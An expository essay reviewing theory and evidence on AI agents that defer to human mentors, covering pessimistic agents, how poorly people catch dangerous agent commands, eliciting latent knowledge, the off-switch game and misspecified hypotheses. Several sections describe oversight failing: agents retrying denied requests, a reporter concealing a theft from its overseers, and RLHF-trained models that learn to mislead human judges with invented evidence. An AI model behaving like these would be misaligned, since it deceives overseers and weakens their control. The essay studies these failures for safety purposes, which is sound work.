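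An action is catastrophic, in the sense used here, if it loses an amount of value that does not shrink to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Missing a single reward of 1 loses only 1 − γ, or 0.001 when γ = 0.999, whereas falling into a trap can lose nearly all the value. A merely sane advisor can therefore make ordinary mistakes constantly and usually choose badly. The agent doesn't copy how often the advisor takes each action, and only needs to see the good action occasionally.

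The algorithm draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and works out which action that hypothesis recommends. If the agent isn't sure that the action is safe, it delegates to the advisor. It discards hypotheses that have become improbable or that recommend actions the advisor turns out to refuse. This is an efficient way to use a mediocre advisor, but it relies completely on the advisor avoiding catastrophic actions. An advisor who takes one by mistake may cause the catastrophe directly, and also gives the agent evidence that the action is safe.

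Kosoy concedes that even this condition is unrealistic for humans. It also makes the theory unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, the purpose she cares about most, because the advisor would already have to be able to avoid all of them alone. Another difficulty is that someone who acts sanely when working alone may not do so when taking over someone else's plan halfway through.

A later version of the theory allows the advisor a small probability of causing an irreversible loss. This is more realistic, but the risks again add up across deferrals. The total has to stay small, so the more often the agent asks, the smaller the risk at each deferral must be.

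### How carefully people supervise AI agents

The closest everyday equivalent to a mentor is a person who approves or rejects an AI coding agent's commands. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

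Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure errors directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A mentor who missed 86% of dangerous commands would make a catastrophic error once in 10,000 queries even if only about one query in 8,600 were dangerous.

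Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic classifier, which blocked 89.0% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

These results should be read with some caution. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier by default. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

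Supervisors seem to do better when they see more requests worth refusing. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people answered prompts about the same seven actions, all of which went beyond what the agent's task allowed. They approved 96 of the 238 requests (40.3%). They did much better than Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. If most queries turn out to be false alarms, a mentor is probably closer to the testers' position.

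In the same experiment, the approval rate of 40.3% means that two reviewers chosen at random could give opposite answers to the same request up to 48% of the time. The figure would be lower if people agreed about some of the seven actions and split over the others. Participants in another group, who had written permission rules in advance, approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt. Their rules had already determined which actions reached a prompt, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

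Inconsistent reviewers are a particular problem if an agent can try again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. A reviewer who approves each version of a bad idea with probability 40%, independently of earlier answers, has a 92% chance of approving at least one of five versions. The practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time.

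Some of these errors come from the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed actions without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, as when it showed a routine-looking command that would run a script with arbitrary contents. These figures don't show how often review fails, because reports of damage leave out the cases where it worked.

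*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people habitually accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. It adds that AI agents create a new difficulty, because the information needed to judge an action may lie in earlier steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to exploit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

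This evidence applies only partly to the mentors in the theorems. A user who answers a permission prompt judges a command that the agent has chosen, whereas a mentor chooses the action. Ebtekar and Cohen stress that their mentors need to know a safe action, not to recognise every catastrophic one. Choosing an action also takes more thought than clicking "approve". The form of the question seems to matter, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The advantage would disappear if engineers had the agent suggest an answer to save the mentor time.

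Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, so experience doesn't simply make people careless. The designs in this literature don't use that skill, because the mentor acts only when the agent hands over control.

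## Questions too subtle for a human to answer

Even an alert and careful mentor may not know enough to answer the agent's question. How much this matters depends on whether the agent asks the mentor to choose what to do now, as in the 2020 and 2026 designs, or to judge whether a plan is safe.

### Choosing an action and judging a plan

Cohen and Hutter prefer to have the mentor choose actions rather than judge the agent's proposals, because a mentor may fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions but is unlikely to stumble on it alone. Suppose ten switching commands, given in the right order, would black out a power grid, and the operator has 100 commands to choose from at each step. An operator who picked commands at random would have a 1 in 10^20 chance of producing the sequence in ten steps. But if the agent proposed the sequence, the operator might well approve it, because each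 command would look ordinary.

This argument assumes the mentor would have to supply the whole sequence. If the agent has already given nine of the ten commands, an operator who picks at random has a 1% chance of completing the sequence. The chance is much higher if the tenth command is routine, such as reconnecting a line.

The agent has little reason to avoid such situations, because it plans as if it will never defer. The ruinous copy predicts zero reward only after the tenth command, so it doesn't lower the value of a plan that gives nine commands and then does something else. The agent will give those nine commands if they increase its reward.

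In an online exchange in *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, Rubi J. Hudson objects more broadly that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen disputes this. He accepts that the combined system kills everyone if the mentor does, but he doesn't count this against the proposal. His reply is convincing if the mentor would have caused the same disaster without the agent, but much weaker if the mentor causes a disaster only because of the situation the agent has created.

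### A power grid that no human understands

Suppose an agent takes over a power grid from operators who ran it by following a manual. Over a year, it learns to carry more power on the same lines by making thousands of small adjustments an hour. The grid is cheaper to run and just as reliable, but no human can explain the settings. Then an unfamiliar kind of fault appears. For every plan, at least one of the world-models the agent has kept predicts ruin, so the zero condition applies and the agent defers.

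The operator has three familiar options. The table gives made-up figures for the chance that each leads to the collapse of the whole grid.

| Operator's action | Grid run by the manual | Grid after a year under the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone | 1% | 60% |
| Return to the manual's settings | 0.1% | 40% |
| Cut off one region | 0.5% | 30% |

Doing nothing is no longer a safe default, because the grid now depends on constant adjustment. The other two options push power onto lines already close to their limits.

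The operator doesn't know these figures, and picking an option at random gives a 43% chance of collapse. Knowing them would lower the chance to 30%, so most of the danger comes from the state of the grid, not from the operator's ignorance.

This case breaks the premise that the mentor is safe in whatever situation the agent hands over. The other premises can all hold: the true world may be in the agent's hypothesis class, the agent may have an accurate model of the operator, and a blackout is easy to describe. Following the manual was safe in every situation that human operators had created, but nobody could have checked whether it would be safe in this one. The safety theorem holds even if the grid collapses, because the operator chose the last action.

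The performance guarantee doesn't help either, because it compares the agent with how well the mentor would do starting from the current situation. If the operator could earn 0.9 on the old grid but only 0.3 on this one, the agent now has to match just 0.3.

A defender of the design could reply that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would never have got into this situation. If operators had always kept lines below 70% of their limits, running one at 90% would be an unprecedented event that a short test could detect. The theorem implies that the agent would then be unlikely to be the first to do it.

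This is a good reply when the agent's methods are new in some easily described way. But each setting might be familiar and only the combination new. Operators produce new combinations every day, so a new combination has plenty of precedents, and there is no short test for whether it is one that operators can't manage.

Designers may also choose a lower β, because an agent that avoids every easily described novelty will find few improvements. In the forum post introducing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen wrote that he was unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. He added that it might never become much better than a human.

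### Keeping the mentor able to act

One possible remedy is for the agent to defer earlier, while the operator can still cope. The 2020 rule tends to do the opposite, because it compares the agent's worst case with what the operator would earn, so the agent asks less often as the operator's prospects get worse. If the operator would earn 0.8 and the agent's worst case is 0.7, the chance of a query is 5% per step under the uniform noise described earlier. If the operator would earn only 0.3, the comparison never triggers a query. The agent then asks only when the zero condition applies, which is when the operator is least able to help.

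The Golden Handcuffs agent would expose the problem sooner, because it also hands over control on a schedule. With one-minute steps and γ = 0.9, after a year it has about a 1.2% chance per step of starting a rollout of about 22 minutes. The operator would therefore take over about every 105 minutes, and would notice early if the grid was becoming hard to manage. However, the agent does nothing to prepare for these handovers, so operators might discover the problem only when a handover causes a collapse.

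Another remedy is to let the agent use only methods that its mentor understands, as the diary rule described earlier would do. A mentor would not build a nuclear reactor without first seeing an explanation of how reactors work, so the agent would have to write that explanation before building a reactor. The grid operators would lose any improvement that nobody can explain to them. They would also have to judge whether each explanation is correct, which is the kind of task that Cohen and Hutter wanted to avoid.

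The agent could instead keep a safe fallback available. Engineers might require that no line exceed 70% of its limit and that a fifth of generating capacity stay in reserve, so that operators can always return to the manual within ten minutes. If the operators have never broken this rule, breaking it is an unprecedented event that a short test can detect, so the safety theorem applies directly.

This is probably the most promising of the three remedies, but engineers must know in advance which conditions make the fallback safe. The theorems are attractive largely because designers don't have to write such conditions down. The spare capacity also costs money, and some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and shutting down a grid cuts off power to hospitals.

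### Getting the agent to report what it knows

In the grid example, knowing the three probabilities would have reduced the risk of collapse from 43% to 30%. The agent's world-models might contain this information even if the operator cannot access it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to train an AI to report facts it uses in its predictions but does not state.

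Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To forecast the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow.

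Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable training answers only in easy cases, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The researchers hope the reporter will then answer hard questions honestly too.

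At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that belief.

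If people answer all 10,000 training questions correctly, both reporters match every answer, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one. If people get 20 wrong, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the direct translator scores 9,980. After training, the two disagree when a theft is too clever for a person to notice, and the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

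More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan may defeat the extra sensors, and Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for better training methods. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. In its example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but the tenth is too quick. The human simulator's answer flips between the ninth attempt and the tenth, although almost nothing in the world has changed.

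The counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

These counterexamples show only that a training method could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case. A direct translator may be easier to learn in practice, but a designer who wants a guarantee can't assume this.

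### Raising the alarm if any reporter does

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes applying the same worst-case reasoning to reporters. The designers train many reporters that fit the data and treat the diamond as stolen if any of them reports that it is gone. This detects every theft the predictor has represented, as long as one reporter is a direct translator. Alternatively, the designers can train a single reporter with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is there, so that it learns to answer "gone" whenever the data leave the question open.

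Sounding the alarm whenever any reporter reports a theft leads to more false alarms as reporters are added. Suppose each reporter wrongly reports a theft on 1% of nights without one, independently of the others. With ten reporters, the alarm sounds on 9.6% of those nights, or about 35 times a year. With 100 reporters, it sounds on 63% of them. The rate would be lower if the reporters tended to make their mistakes on the same nights.

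The method also needs at least one direct translator among the reporters. The Alignment Research Center had made a similar point about proposals to train several reporters and require them to agree. Such a group helps only if it already includes direct translators, and obtaining even one would solve most of the problem. Cohen's rule requires less, because one direct translator can raise the alarm even if a thousand human simulators disagree, but it doesn't ensure that the reporters include one.

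If describing the direct translator takes 20 more bits than describing the human simulator, a prior that favours short programs makes the direct translator about a million times less probable. To keep it in consideration, the designers must also consider other reporters that are equally improbable. One of these might answer "gone" whenever anything about the situation is unfamiliar. This reporter is short and fits the training data perfectly. Including it would set off the alarm in every new situation, harmful or not.

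Cohen suggests several ways to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism. Designers can add training data showing that particular courses of action are fine, or use methods that make bad reporters more complicated, so that less pessimism is needed. They can also make the agent pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether it is lying. It could then stay neutral about others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

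He also argues that an agent hampered too much by pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. That seems right for the vault, where a guard can go and look at the diamond. The argument is less reassuring for the power grid, where stopping the agent leaves the operator with three dangerous options.

### When the human sees less than the AI

Even an AI that shares the human's goals may do better if it doesn't always defer. In an earlier model, the off-switch game, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. If the human is rational and knows everything relevant, the AI loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to cases where each side may see something the other does not.

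In the main example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI's code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Both receive the payoff in the table if the code runs, and 0 if it does not.

| Operating system | Old-version code | New-version code |
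|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the person stops it. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so the person approves it. The overall average payoff is 1.

The pair do better if the AI runs old-version code immediately and waits only when the code is for the new version. Old-version code then earns 3 or −1, for an average of 1. When the AI waits, the person stops the code on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. This raises the overall average to 1.75. The person can infer from the AI's waiting that the code is for the new version, but only because the AI doesn't wait when it has written old-version code.

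If the AI could tell the human which kind of code it had written, it could wait every time, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is optimal if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. But the AI never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to its own.

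Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an AI that always waits, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the full number, always waiting gives an average of 7/6, but the best average is 4/3, which requires the AI to run one of its two kinds of code without asking.

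The power grid operator is an extreme, unfavourable case because the operator sees far less than the agent. An AI that fully shared the operator's goals might do best to keep control, but people build agents that defer because they can't be sure the goals match. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything a person cares about, so avoiding shutdown to increase those payoffs may still be a problem. Their game also has only one round, a rational human, and no penalty for asking.

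### How well people spot convincing errors

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed commands that were clearly dangerous. Errors are harder to catch when an AI's output looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes such errors even harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of.

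They trained two small language models on automated stand-ins for human approval. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. A program counted as approved if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because judges in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

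Real people then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The question task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and access to the passage. The programming task had ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned a bonus for judging correctly.

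| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, trained on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

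The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Less effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, and slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds compared with 540).

Wen and colleagues found that the question-answering model misled people because it had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easier to find.

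When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, which a mentor also does when scoring the agent's work.

They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, an approach related to the reporters that Christiano and colleagues propose. Other researchers had built a detector that scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A similar detector did little better than chance on the model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

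The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and with only ten students, the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The time limits matter even more, because the judges in the question task failed on questions that humans can answer given enough time. People without time limits had supplied the correct answers. The same experiment would be hard to run on questions no human can answer, because nobody could supply the correct answers needed to score the judges.

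The results support Cohen and Hutter's decision not to ask mentors to judge plans. But an operator who takes over an unfamiliar grid has to rely on the agent's account of what is happening. To choose an action, the operator then has to judge whether that account is true.

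## When the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses

In the grid example, the agent at least asked for help, because one of the world-models it had kept predicted ruin. An agent gets no such warning if all its world-models are wrong in the same way. Statisticians call a hypothesis class misspecified when it leaves out the process that produces the data, so for these agents misspecification means that realizability fails.

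An agent's hypotheses probably leave out the true world in most cases. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) assume that their agent's hypotheses include the exact policy of the person it imitates. They concede that this is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

### Where the safety proof needs the true world

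The proof of Theorem 11 needs a floor under the true world's posterior, because the ruinous copy's posterior falls along with it.

Cohen and Hutter get this floor from the inverse of the posterior, 1/w(μ | h), where h is the history. When an outcome x occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies this inverse by m(x)/μ(x), where m(x) is the probability that the agent's whole mixture of world-models gave to x. The expected multiplier is

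Σ μ(x) · m(x)/μ(x) = Σ m(x) = 1.

The inverse therefore stays level on average, and this is what lets Doob's inequality limit how far the posterior can fall.

The cancellation works only because μ is both the source of the outcomes and the hypothesis. For a false world-model ν, the expected multiplier on the inverse of its posterior is Σ μ(x) · m(x)/ν(x). This can exceed 1 at every step, so ν's posterior can sink towards zero. If the true world is outside the class, w(μ) is 0, and the theorem's bound divides by zero.

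### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two world-models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and one with 0.7. It starts out equally confident in both. Each heads multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.4 model by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, and each tails multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2. One heads and one tails together multiply the odds by 8/7, so 50 of each raise them to (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1. On average, each toss adds about 0.067 nats of evidence for the 0.4 model, where one nat multiplies the odds by 2.72.

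The 0.4 model now has a posterior of 99.9%, so at β = 0.99 the worst-case set contains only that model, which is false. This result depends partly on chance, since over many runs of 100 tosses the agent would keep only the 0.4 model about 62% of the time and only the 0.7 model about 4% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, it would keep only the 0.4 model in about 99.9% of runs, so more data would make the agent more certain without correcting its error.

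Suppose the agent can bet on each toss, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or decline for a reward of 0.55. It sees the result of every toss, even when it declines. While it keeps both models, its worst-case expected reward is 0.4 for betting on heads and 0.3 for betting on tails, so it declines. Once it has dropped the 0.7 model, it expects 0.6 from betting on tails, so it bets on tails every time, even though it knows that its mentor would always decline.

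The agent expects to earn 0.6 from its own plan but actually earns 0.5. Its mentor earns 0.55, which is less than the agent expects to earn by itself, so the agent never asks for help. It was cautious at first, but learning made it reckless. The guarantee that it eventually matches its mentor also fails.

### A danger that no hypothesis contains

The agent loses only a little reward in the coin example, but the same gap can keep it from foreseeing a disaster. Suppose an agent controls the valves in a water main and earns 0.9 for closing a valve quickly and 0.8 for closing it slowly. Human operators close valves slowly except in a few urgent cases a day. Each quick closing weakens the pipe slightly, and the pipe will burst after about 10,000 of them. The agent's world-models differ on water demand, but in all of them the pipe never wears out.

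Every world-model predicts a reward of 0.9 from a quick closing, so the worst-case prediction is also 0.9. The mentor would earn less, so the agent closes valves quickly, hundreds of times a day, and never asks the mentor. A higher β makes no difference, because even if the agent kept every world-model it has, the worst case could only be an outcome that one of them predicts.

Some protection remains despite misspecification. Cohen and Hutter note that their theorem extends to any class that contains a ruinous copy of each of its members. If a false world-model in such a class comes to dominate the posterior, its ruinous copy also keeps some weight. Suppose the coin-betting agent also has a button that nobody has ever pressed. Each coin model has a copy, with 1% of its prior weight, in which pressing the button ends all reward. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the copy of the 0.4 model still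 has a posterior of about 1%. At β = 0.995 the agent keeps this copy among the models it considers, so it still doesn't press the button, even though it is wrong about the coin.

How far this goes depends on the class of world-models. In a class of N world-models, the leading one always has a posterior of at least 1/N, so the posterior of its copy also has a lower bound. In an infinite class that lacks the true world, less and less probable world-models may keep taking the lead, and there is in general no limit on how thinly the posterior spreads.

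The safety proof for the Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't require the agent to give the true world any weight. Ebtekar and Cohen claim that their agent cannot act on misspecification in situations its mentors would not enter. The claim doesn't cover situations mentors do enter, and operators sometimes close valves quickly. A different weakness of the 2026 design is that false alarms might never stop, because the bound on its deferrals contains ln(1/w(μ)), which is infinite when the true world's weight, w(μ), is 0.

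### Whether all computable worlds are enough

The usual reply is to make the class so large that nothing is missing. Cohen and Hutter suggest the set of all semicomputable world-models, meaning roughly every world whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. They say this would make realizability an innocuous assumption. The set includes world-models in which pipes wear out, as well as one with no physics of metal fatigue in which ruin simply follows the 10,000th quick closing.

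This answers the objection for an idealised agent, but no computer can run that agent exactly. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best pessimistic value by considering every possible history for the next log ε / log γ steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 44 steps. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible outcomes, so the algorithm must evaluate 8^44, or about 5 × 10^39, histories before every action. A working agent needs a much smaller class of hypotheses or a much cruder search, and then it matters again whether the class contains the true world.

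A bounded agent also cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains itself. A program that simulated the whole world would have to simulate the agent's computer, which would be running that program alongside many others. Other agents of similar size create the same problem. Suppose two trading programs each try to predict the other's next bid by simulating the other program. The first program's simulation of the second must include the second's simulation of the first, and so on without end.

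Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of policies that is broad enough to be useful and still contains the policies of agents who plan with that same class. The class of all computable policies fails because the policy of an agent that plans optimally over it is not computable. Theorists have constructed classes that succeed, but only by giving the agents an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can.

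In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about the imitation paper, Cohen argues that an agent's presence in its own world is not a serious theoretical problem. If the walls of the agent's computer never break, "the actual world" and "the world outside the computer, given that its walls don't break" predict the same observations. The second description doesn't have to include the agent, and it is just as true for a Bayesian agent.

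This reply deals with the agent's own computer as long as nothing damages or alters it. A designer could treat any such damage as a trap, but would then need a mentor who knows which actions lead to it. The reply doesn't help with the rival trading program, which is outside the walls.

Greater capability can therefore reduce misspecification or add to it. An agent with more memory can represent more worlds, and according to the same post, an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Misspecification about pipes and human mentors should therefore shrink as agents grow. But a capable agent is also likely to work among other capable agents, including copies of itself, and its plans may create new machines. If an agent and its rivals all double their memory, it may be no closer to a complete model of them.

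Even if the true world is in the class, it can have too little weight for the chosen β. Its weight depends on the programming language used to define the prior, and Cohen and colleagues say there are no clear criteria for choosing that language. Similarly, Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

Ebtekar and Cohen explain that with a universal prior, the agent's confidence that *all* its future rewards will be non-negative may also grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future usually grows much sooner, and their proof relies on this.

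### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

A very rich class of hypotheses has the opposite problem of containing too much. The class of all programs, for example, includes some that predict correctly for years and then make a false prediction when it would do the most harm. A program might do this by accident, or it might simulate intelligent beings who choose when to mislead the agent.

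A mesa-optimizer is a program that arises inside a learning system and pursues its own goals. Inner alignment is the wider problem of making a learned system pursue the goal its designers intended. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, also from 2021, criticizes most earlier work on inner alignment for being informal or only semi-formal.

The agent in the imitation paper receives no reward and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its hypotheses are policies the demonstrator might be following. At each step, it keeps every policy whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that policy and all more probable ones. It sets the probability of each action to the lowest that any kept policy gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

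Suppose the agent keeps three policies, which give a left turn probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a right turn 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The agent turns left with probability 0.7, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the three, a harmful policy can only lower the chance that the agent acts without asking, so it can't make the agent do something the demonstrator would not. Even counting the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked, no action is more than twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

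Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. They also prove that queries become rarer and that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. These proofs require the true policy to be in the class. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

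One test of the method used a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

The formal bounds are far weaker than that. In this example, the upper bound on the sum of the cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10^50. The guarantee about unlikely events applies only to events that the demonstrator has less than a 1 in N chance of causing, where N has more than ten quadrillion digits.

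Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent has weaker protection against harmful hypotheses, because a false world-model can make good plans look bad. Suppose plan A earns 0.8 and plan B earns 0.7, but B also injures people, which the reward doesn't count. A world-model that falsely predicts 0 for A and 0.7 for B makes the agent prefer B. If the mentor would choose A, the agent has a 5% chance of asking at each step under the uniform noise described earlier. It would therefore probably carry out B before a query exposed the false prediction. If B is unprecedented, its ruinous copy can still prevent the agent from carrying it out.

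The discussion under Cohen's post was mostly about how many queries this protection would require. One commenter imagined a million hypotheses about the demonstrator, of which one is true. Each day, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On one unknown day, that hypothesis is the true one, and all the others predict a catastrophic action. The agent therefore has to query every day to be safe, and each query may eliminate just one hypothesis, so it may need a million queries. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w.

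Cohen accepted the conclusion and said that his own bound was worse, growing roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. But he thought the example was contrived, because most false hypotheses get ordinary observations wrong. If each observation eliminates half of them, a million are gone after about 20 observations. Only hypotheses that could predict correctly but sometimes don't would remain, and their prior weight relative to the true hypothesis is then what matters.

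Another commenter turned this into an algorithm for a demonstrator who chooses between two options and never acts at random. It assumes that the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true one has at least δ. The agent acts without asking only if all the remaining hypotheses agree, or if those that favour one option outweigh the others by more than ε. With a lead that large, removing the harmful hypotheses could not change the decision. At first, each query eliminates about half the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so the total number of queries is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

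With ε at 1% and δ at one in 100,000, this is about a thousand queries. The first commenter agreed that it settled the question for this simple case, and expected on the order of (ε/δ)² queries for demonstrators who act at random. But the commenter also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would make the number of queries impractically large.

The ratio could be that large because the true hypothesis has to specify both the laws of nature and where in the universe the agent's sensors are. Suppose intelligent beings in some other simple universe simulate agents that are about to make important decisions. The hypothesis that the agent is in such a simulation explains its situation in fewer bits. The second commenter proposed a prior that ignores the bits each hypothesis uses to locate the sensors, up to a large limit, which would remove this advantage. The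 first replied that the prior would have other flaws and that an attacker needs only one. The second thought most flaws would affect the true hypothesis and the harmful ones about equally. The debate did not settle this, and nobody has a way to measure the ratio.

The first commenter also worried that comparing many hypotheses could multiply the computation required by ε/δ, because efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Their other worry was that many AI systems might stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting is itself dangerous. The algorithm assumes that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe. The power grid operator with three bad options shows how this assumption can fail.

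### Hypotheses that leave some things open

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to introduce in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than the single distribution of an ordinary world-model. The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward across that set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces such sets to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called them credal sets, and notes that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

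For the coin, one such hypothesis is that the probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.7 and may vary from toss to toss. The fair coin satisfies it. The worst-case probability of winning is again 0.4 for a bet on heads and 0.3 for a bet on tails, so the agent declines to bet. The range is part of the hypothesis, and no number of fair tosses contradicts it, whereas in the 2020 design evidence shrank the worst-case set until one false model was left.

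A hypothesis can also be precise about one thing and leave another unspecified. Suppose even-numbered tosses land heads at least 90% of the time, and odd-numbered ones follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. The agent can bet on heads on even tosses and decline to bet on odd ones, which guarantees an average of (0.9 + 0.55)/2, or about 0.73.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines a hypothesis as true if the real environment's probabilities always lie within the hypothesis's sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. Regret is how far an algorithm's reward falls short of the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. An algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis in the class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

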